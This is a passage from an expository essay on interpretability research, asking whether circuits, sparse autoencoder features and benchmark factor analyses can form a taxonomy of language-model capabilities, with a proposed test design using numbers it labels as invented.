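Each of these neurons follows a simple rule instead of carrying out the method children learn at school. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a pattern of digits. No single rule gives the answer, but together they make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. When they switched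 off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

We could describe this as one mechanism with many parts or as many mechanisms whose outputs combine to determine the answer. The faithfulness score is 0.96 either way. For a taxonomy, it matters more that different problems involve different rules, and that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation, such as addition or division, are unique to it.

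Changing how a problem is written seems to matter less. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that the models used for all three. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

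The repair is less informative than it sounds, because neurons this late in the model help produce the answer. Copying their activations from a run with the same numbers may simply insert the right answer. The study also examined only the later layers, and a model could process a word problem and a line of code quite differently before the same neurons become active. Still, the shared neurons tended to follow the same kinds of rule in every format, which supports a common final stage.

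### Many circuits for the same prompts

A difference between two circuits is hard to interpret because a model can have several circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both favoured the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had just 11 connections in common.

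Chen and colleagues also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that such circuits should exist. A model's answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, and many different subsets can add up to nearly the same total. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer if the score is at least 5. Then any five connections form a working circuit. There are 252 such circuits, and some pairs share no connections, even though the model only does one thing, adding up all ten.

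They also argue that no small core is essential. Their evidence is a circuit of only three connections that gets 86.7% of the prompts right. Removing any one of the three from the full model has almost no effect, but removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model does depend on this route. When they excluded all three connections, they couldn't find a circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task, but they found good ones after treating the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. This agrees with Rai and colleagues that the task's name covers more than one case.

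The choice of method adds further variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing the replacement activations and the way scores are combined can produce an almost entirely different circuit for the same task, with an overlap of 0.086. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 to match a verb to its subject. The circuits formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The paper concludes that averaging over templates is a mistake. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also reports families of circuits for indirect object identification, but the prompt features that distinguish the families differ between models.

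Low overlap between circuits can be misleading, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of words, and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialised for rare or common words. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The researchers call the apparent specialisation "phantom specialization".

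Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components. The circuits in these models differed both in structure and in what they could do. Circuits should therefore be compared by testing whether each works on the other prompts, as Rai and colleagues did. The two studies agree where they overlap, because sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. When *Beyond Patching* (2026) clustered 12 tasks in GPT-2, two differently worded versions of a number-comparison task also grouped together.

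The existence of many circuits somewhat weakens the evidence from the seven failures. If the prompts with names have many working circuits, the one Rai and colleagues extracted may fail on letters while another would succeed. They could check this by extracting, say, 20 circuits for each variant and testing whether nearly all of them fail to transfer.

### The size of the parts

The answer also depends on what a circuit is made of. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models and extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They tested the circuits for consistency (whether the same parts recur from prompt to prompt) and specificity (whether removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit).

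| Parts of the circuit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half the prompts | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of large model components, each task seems to have one stable circuit, but the circuit for addition is nearly the same as the one for school science questions. Circuits made of neurons differ between tasks, but hardly any of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recur across the task's other prompts. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. We therefore can't count a model's mechanisms without first choosing the size of the components.

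This can be consistent with the finding that arithmetic and entity binding have different circuits, because the studies tested different things. Rai and colleagues compared connections and tested whether a circuit is enough for a task, while Li and Subramani removed whole components and tested whether the task needs them. Two tasks can share most of their components but connect them differently. Anderson and Penner-Wilger found something similar in the brain, where different kinds of task shared many regions but few connections.

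Using one row per named task is therefore risky when clustering a model's tasks. A row called "indirect object identification" would average the prompts with names and the prompts with letters before clustering, and no later step could separate them. It is safer to start with a row for each prompt or narrow variant and merge rows when their circuits prove interchangeable.

The old name may still be worth keeping, since multiple realisation alone is no reason to split a category. Under Boyd's rule, a category should be split only if its mechanisms predict different behaviour. For example, disrupting the connections found only in the letter circuit should make a model fail with letters but still succeed with names. A transfer score can't establish this, because it tests the circuit alone rather than the model with the circuit removed.

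## When would such clusters amount to a taxonomy of capabilities?

Suppose researchers cluster prompts by the circuits a model uses to process them and get 20 groups. Before calling these groups capabilities, they would need evidence that the groups reflect the model and not the clustering method. They would also need evidence that the groups help predict what the model can do, and so far there is much less evidence of this second kind.

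### Five tests of a cluster

The easiest test is whether the clusters do better than random groupings. In the toy table of four tasks, there are three ways to form two pairs, so a random pairing would match {A, B} and {C, D} a third of the time. With hundreds of tasks, a good match is very unlikely to be luck. But the test then becomes too easy to pass, because almost any regularity, even the length of the texts, is enough to beat chance.

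Clusters should also be stable when k, the number of clusters, changes. If k rises from 8 to 9, one cluster should split in two while the other seven stay much the same. If the items reshuffle among all nine, the boundaries were probably arbitrary.

A harder test is to repeat the whole procedure. In brain research, this means scanning new people, ideally while they do new tasks. For language models, it can mean retraining the autoencoder or the model itself from a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. A cluster that appears with only one seed is evidence about only that training run.

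Researchers can also build the clusters from some of the data and test whether they predict the rest. This exposes clusters that only fit noise, but the test is weak if the held-out data closely resemble the data used to build the clusters.

Finally, researchers can test a group of features by suppressing it. If the group carries out some function, suppressing it should harm the tasks that need the function more than it harms other tasks. It should also harm those tasks more than suppressing an equal number of random features would.

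The five tests can show that a cluster is real, but a cluster that passes them all could still be a topic rather than a capability. Features for French text, for example, would probably beat random groupings, reappear after retraining, and predict activity on new French text, and suppressing them would probably make the model's French worse.

### Do features come back after retraining?

Retraining is a serious test for any map made of sparse autoencoder features, because many of the features don't reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same texts, changing only the random seed. They paired features across two autoencoders to maximize similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared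 in a small Pythia model, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, where they used a larger autoencoder.

Training more autoencoders didn't solve the problem. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so a single run can miss meaningful features. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

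Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run. They used a different model, a smaller autoencoder and a looser definition of a match than Paulo and Belrose, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

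Larger autoencoders tend to have a smaller share of features with a match after retraining. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), that share was 91.8% for an autoencoder with 512 features, 87.0% for one with 4,096, and 54.5% for one with 32,768. The largest also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, and Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers the overlap too. The autoencoders in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama, so many of their features might not have a match after retraining.

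The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features and measured how much worse GPT-2's predictions became. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and the predictions still worsened much less. Many of the unstable features respond to fragments of words, judging by their automatic descriptions, 39% of which contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

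Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same subspace. Suppose one autoencoder learns three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so no features match, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same space as those from another.

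Clusters could therefore be more stable than the features in them. If all three features fall into one cluster in each run, the cluster recurs even though none of its features do. Researchers could check this by assigning each text to its most active cluster in each run, then comparing the two groupings of texts with the adjusted Rand index.

Good descriptions can't replace this check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but some of their automatic descriptions still scored highly.

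NeuroCogMap finds its parcels using autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma. Paulo and Belrose learned from the company's interpretability team that these autoencoders all started from the same random seed. Features in neighbouring layers may therefore be more alike than they would be with separate seeds, which could make it easier for a parcel to span several layers.

### How the studies did

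The table shows how the main brain and model studies did on the five tests. "Partly" means that the results were mixed or that the study passed only against a weak comparison. A dash means there is no clear result, not that the study failed. The brain studies analysed existing scans or published articles, so they couldn't include interventions.

| Study | Beats random groupings | Survives a change in k | Recurs in new data or after retraining | Predicts held-out data | Intervention works as expected |
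|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (brain networks) | – | Passed | Partly | – | Not possible |
| Beam and colleagues (brain domains) | Passed | Partly | – | Passed | Not possible |
| Quah and colleagues (brain factors) | Passed | – | Passed | Partly | Not possible |
| Li and colleagues (lobes of features) | Passed | – | – | – | – |
| NeuroCogMap (parcels) | Passed | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
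| Bhandari and colleagues (modules) | – | – | – | – | Failed |
| Gordon and colleagues (token clusters) | Passed | – | Partly | – | – |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* (reasoning steps) | Passed | – | Partly | – | Passed |
| Specht and colleagues (activation clusters) | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Rai and colleagues (prompt clusters) | Partly | Failed | – | – | Partly |

Most of the clear passes are in the first column, which is the easiest test. Rai and colleagues' method fails on k because it found far too many clusters when the number was not set in advance. Michaud's and Kangaslahti's groups also tried their methods on artificial tasks with known answers, and both methods recovered some of the structure.

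The brain studies have stronger evidence from held-out data, partly because Beam's and Quah's groups set out to outperform an existing framework. Most of the language model studies compare their clusters only with random ones, not with simpler groupings such as those based on wording.

### Where human labels can still get in

An algorithm that never sees a task's name can still depend on human categories in at least five ways.

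- The inputs: clusters can only reflect differences between the texts or tasks that somebody chose.
- The units: somebody has to choose between neurons, features and whole blocks of weights.
- The number of clusters: even an automatic rule can include human preferences, as when Sun and colleagues favoured values of k that gave clear descriptions.
- The names: a language model learned its vocabulary from people, so having it write the names doesn't remove human categories. Sun and colleagues had three people check 60 of the parcel descriptions, which can catch inaccurate names but can't make the vocabulary independent.
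- The benchmark used for scoring: if people wrote a benchmark to test "reasoning", a grouping that resembles their idea of reasoning has an advantage.

Human categories can also be easy to find in a model when researchers look for them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, the scheme that inspired NeuroCogMap's hierarchy, from the activations of four small open models. They used 1,128 questions that educators had labelled with the taxonomy's six levels. Accuracy reached 90% between the second and eleventh layer, depending on the model, compared with 17% for guessing.

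This shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the levels, but not that the model sorts questions by level. Some of the information was in the wording, since accuracy was already well above chance in the earliest layers. The classifiers also confused "apply" with "create". Raimondi and Gabbrielli think this is because both kinds of question are often phrased as instructions.

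### From mechanism to capability

A capability is something a model can do reliably. A circuit or a cluster of features describes how the model processes a text. A model can process two problems in the same way but get only one of them right, so evidence about its mechanisms doesn't by itself show what it can do reliably.

Interventions don't fully close this gap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but we can't infer from this which questions about bridges the model would answer correctly.

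Mechanisms can still reveal what test scores miss. In grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz also describe, a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to solve new ones. A test made of the training examples could miss this change, since the model can answer them correctly both before and after it. Someone who saw that a general rule had replaced the memorised answers could predict that the model would succeed on new problems.

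Beckmann and Queloz add that models use general rules and crude shortcuts side by side. One benchmark score can therefore combine answers from both. If clusters separated the rules from the shortcuts, we might learn where the model's success will extend to new problems.

To count as a taxonomy of capabilities, clusters should help us predict a model's performance on unseen tasks better than rival groupings do. NeuroCogMap includes a somewhat similar comparison, although it concerns people's choices. AI agents used the parcels to suggest improvements to a standard model of how people play a two-stage decision game, while other agents with the same search budget had only the behavioural data. On two held-out datasets, the model based on parcels had AIC scores (lower is better) of 262 and 466, compared with 269 and 474 for the one based on behaviour alone. The parcels seem to have added some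 information, though this was one search on one kind of game.

### The human-made rival

Fang and colleagues built their taxonomy of 14 domains and 91 subskills by having ten research assistants search 50 years of psychological literature for definitions and tests. They then merged or dropped some concepts and adapted the rest to language models. For instance, they left out fine motor control and split language into understanding meaning and using language in context.

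The domains form three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom. Language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind are in the middle. Planning, creativity, moral reasoning and other domains that combine several abilities are at the top. Fang and colleagues assigned the layers by how early an ability develops in children and by whether other abilities seem to rely on it. When the two criteria disagreed, they gave more weight to the second.

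Unlike most of the data-driven clusters, this taxonomy has clearly named categories and defined relations between them. From these relations we can predict, for example, that if reasoning relies on memory, damaging a model's memory should harm its reasoning. But Fang and colleagues start by observing that language models often do well on advanced tasks while failing at elementary ones such as counting. This is a reason to doubt that an order of abilities taken from children will suit a language model, though it doesn't refute the layers, since counting isn't one of the domains.

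The taxonomy was also used to classify 15,934 papers about language models. Theory of mind and social interaction appeared together about 31 times as often as chance would predict, a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of nearly 5. We can infer from this which capabilities researchers tend to study together, but not whether those capabilities share a mechanism.

Benchmark scores give some support to human-defined categories. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks from different ones. Benchmarks in the same category therefore agree slightly more, but most of the agreement between benchmarks does not depend on category.

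### Factors in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports this pattern across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Researchers can run factor analysis on such scores, with models in place of people. The analysis doesn't require access to a model's internals, so it also works for commercial models.

Researchers disagree about the number of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one, which accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also found one large component, plus a borderline second one that it describes as roughly "good at agentic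 tasks, but bad at vision".

The rule for counting factors explains some of this. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, where 1 equals the variation in one benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the variation, and the second was 0.91. Random tables of the same size rarely gave a second eigenvalue above 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule that keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Zhu's second factor would have failed that rule too, so the choice of models and benchmarks must also matter. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes similar conflicts in earlier work partly to benchmarks that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

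The large general factor may not be a capability. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in this factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in an older set of scores similarly tracked model size. Newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, which could make separate capabilities look like one.

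Kearns tried to fix this with a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. The largest factor's share of the common variation fell from 72% to 41%. However, a version that transformed the scores in the same way but left out size gave almost the same split, so the transformation probably explains most of the drop. Kearns also predicted scores on 19 held-out subtasks, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it.

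The names of factors can be as doubtful as the names of clusters. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 5,055 models on 858 questions and found three factors, which it called quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The questions most typical of each factor came mostly from one benchmark, which was different for each factor. Each factor might therefore represent either a general ability or just the style of one benchmark's questions.

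Zhu's study shows that prediction is a better test than counting factors, because a few extra factors can be useful for prediction even when a statistical rule finds only one. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or other practical jobs, and these formed no separate factor under the rule fixed in advance. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. Using three factors instead of a single average score raised the share of variation explained on the four practical benchmarks from 77% to 81%. The single average did better with a different family of prediction methods, but those methods were less accurate overall.

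Benchmark scores alone can predict how a model will do on other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though most models had no score on most benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model capture most of the differences between models' scores. Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, their method predicts its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Internal clusters would have to improve on this, or predict something it can't, such as how a model will do on a kind of task that no benchmark covers.

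### Tasks that a model invents

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a language model to choose the tasks. Acting as a scientist, the model looks at a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one, and writes the code to run it. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to existing tasks. A second model, or another copy of the same one, attempts the remaining tasks, and an automatic check or a language model grades the answers.

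With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks, which an algorithm sorted into 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. People judged 92% of the tasks they checked to be clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the marking, though less so for the hardest tasks. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

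Having GPT-4o propose the tasks removes the human choice of tasks, but not of categories, because GPT-4o learned what counts as an interesting task from human writing and had to state which capability each task measures. The algorithm clustered the written descriptions of the tasks without using the model's performance or activations, so a cluster could contain tasks that the model solves in quite different ways. The list was also incomplete, since about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

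The tasks may be more useful than the clusters because they supply varied problems, at about ten cents each, for comparing all the groupings.

### Designing a decisive comparison

Zhu's approach of hiding one benchmark at a time is a good template for testing internal clusters. With a language model, we can also make altered copies and see which tasks get better or worse together. All the numbers below are invented.

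1. Take an open model and 600 narrow tasks, including some that a model invented. Use 400 to build the groupings and hide the other 200. Hide whole families of tasks together, so that a hidden task isn't just a rewording of a known one.
2. Group the 400 known tasks by the model's activations or circuits, by the 14 human-made domains, by factors in other models' scores, by descriptions that a model writes, by wording, and at random. Use 14 groups each time, so that no method benefits from having more.
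3. Assign each hidden task to a group under every method, before measuring anything on the altered copies.
4. Make 40 copies of the model and change each one differently, for example by training it further on one kind of text or by deleting some of its weights. Measure how much its accuracy on each task changes.
5. Predict the change on a hidden task from the average change on the known tasks in its group.

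Suppose one copy loses 30 points of accuracy on sums in digits, 28 on sums in words, 26 on date calculations and 2 on logic puzzles. The hidden task is adding times, such as 2 hours 50 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes. A human-made grouping might put it with the sums and the logic puzzles, which predicts a loss of (30 + 28 + 2) / 3 = 20 points. If the internal clusters put it with the sums and the dates, they predict a loss of (30 + 28 + 26) / 3 = 28. Averaging all four tasks predicts 21.5. If the actual loss is 27 points, the internal clusters are off by 1, the human-made grouping by 7, and the overall average by 5.5.

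Repeating this for 40 copies and 200 hidden tasks gives 8,000 predictions for each method. The results might look like this:

| Grouping | Average error in points (invented) |
|---|---|
| None: average of all known tasks | 8.0 |
| Random groups | 8.3 |
| Wording | 7.1 |
| Descriptions written by a model | 6.9 |
| Human-made domains | 6.6 |
| Factors in other models' scores | 6.2 |
| Internal clusters | 5.1 |

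The internal clusters score 1.1 points higher here than the best alternative. We should judge whether this is luck by the number of tasks rather than the number of predictions, because the 40 predictions about one task aren't independent. If the advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval is about 1.1 ± 0.55 with 200 hidden tasks. With only 50, it would be about 1.1 ± 1.1, and the result would be in doubt.

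If the internal clusters did no better than wording, they would probably be topics or formats. If they did better than wording but no better than the human-made domains, psychology's existing vocabulary would be better than critics expect, and we would have little reason to replace it.

The changes in step 4 must not follow any of the groupings. If the researchers damaged the model one internal cluster at a time, the tasks in each cluster would fail together, giving the internal clusters an unfair advantage. That kind of damage belongs in a separate test. Suppose suppressing a cluster lowers accuracy by 24 points on the hidden tasks assigned to it and by 5 on the others, while suppressing random parts of the same size lowers both by about 6. This would be strong evidence that those tasks depend on the cluster, if the researchers had fixed the strength of the suppression beforehand.

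Researchers should then repeat the whole analysis with a retrained autoencoder and a second model. A fuller version would also let a task belong to several groups, since most tasks need more than one capability.

### What carries over from brains

Researchers could not run this experiment on people, because they cannot copy a brain. With a language model, they can also return to the undamaged original after every intervention, whereas a neurologist usually has no detailed record of how a patient performed before an injury.

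Some problems from brain research, such as the choice of tasks, also apply to language models. Models are a poor substitute for a population of people because many share training data or descend from the same base model, and Zhu's 96 configurations include only 89 distinct models. Forty altered copies of one model vary even less, so a success with them would show how that model is organised and perhaps not much about others.

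The studies of internal clusters also use small open models, mostly GPT-2, Pythia, and versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with a few billion weights. The recent analyses of benchmark scores include the strongest commercial models, whose weights outside researchers can't examine. Larger models may be organised differently, and Paulo and Belrose found that their autoencoders' features were less repeatable in Llama than in the much smaller Pythia. Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the basic tools work on some bigger models. Developers could therefore run the comparison on their own models, but outsiders couldn't check the result without access to the weights.
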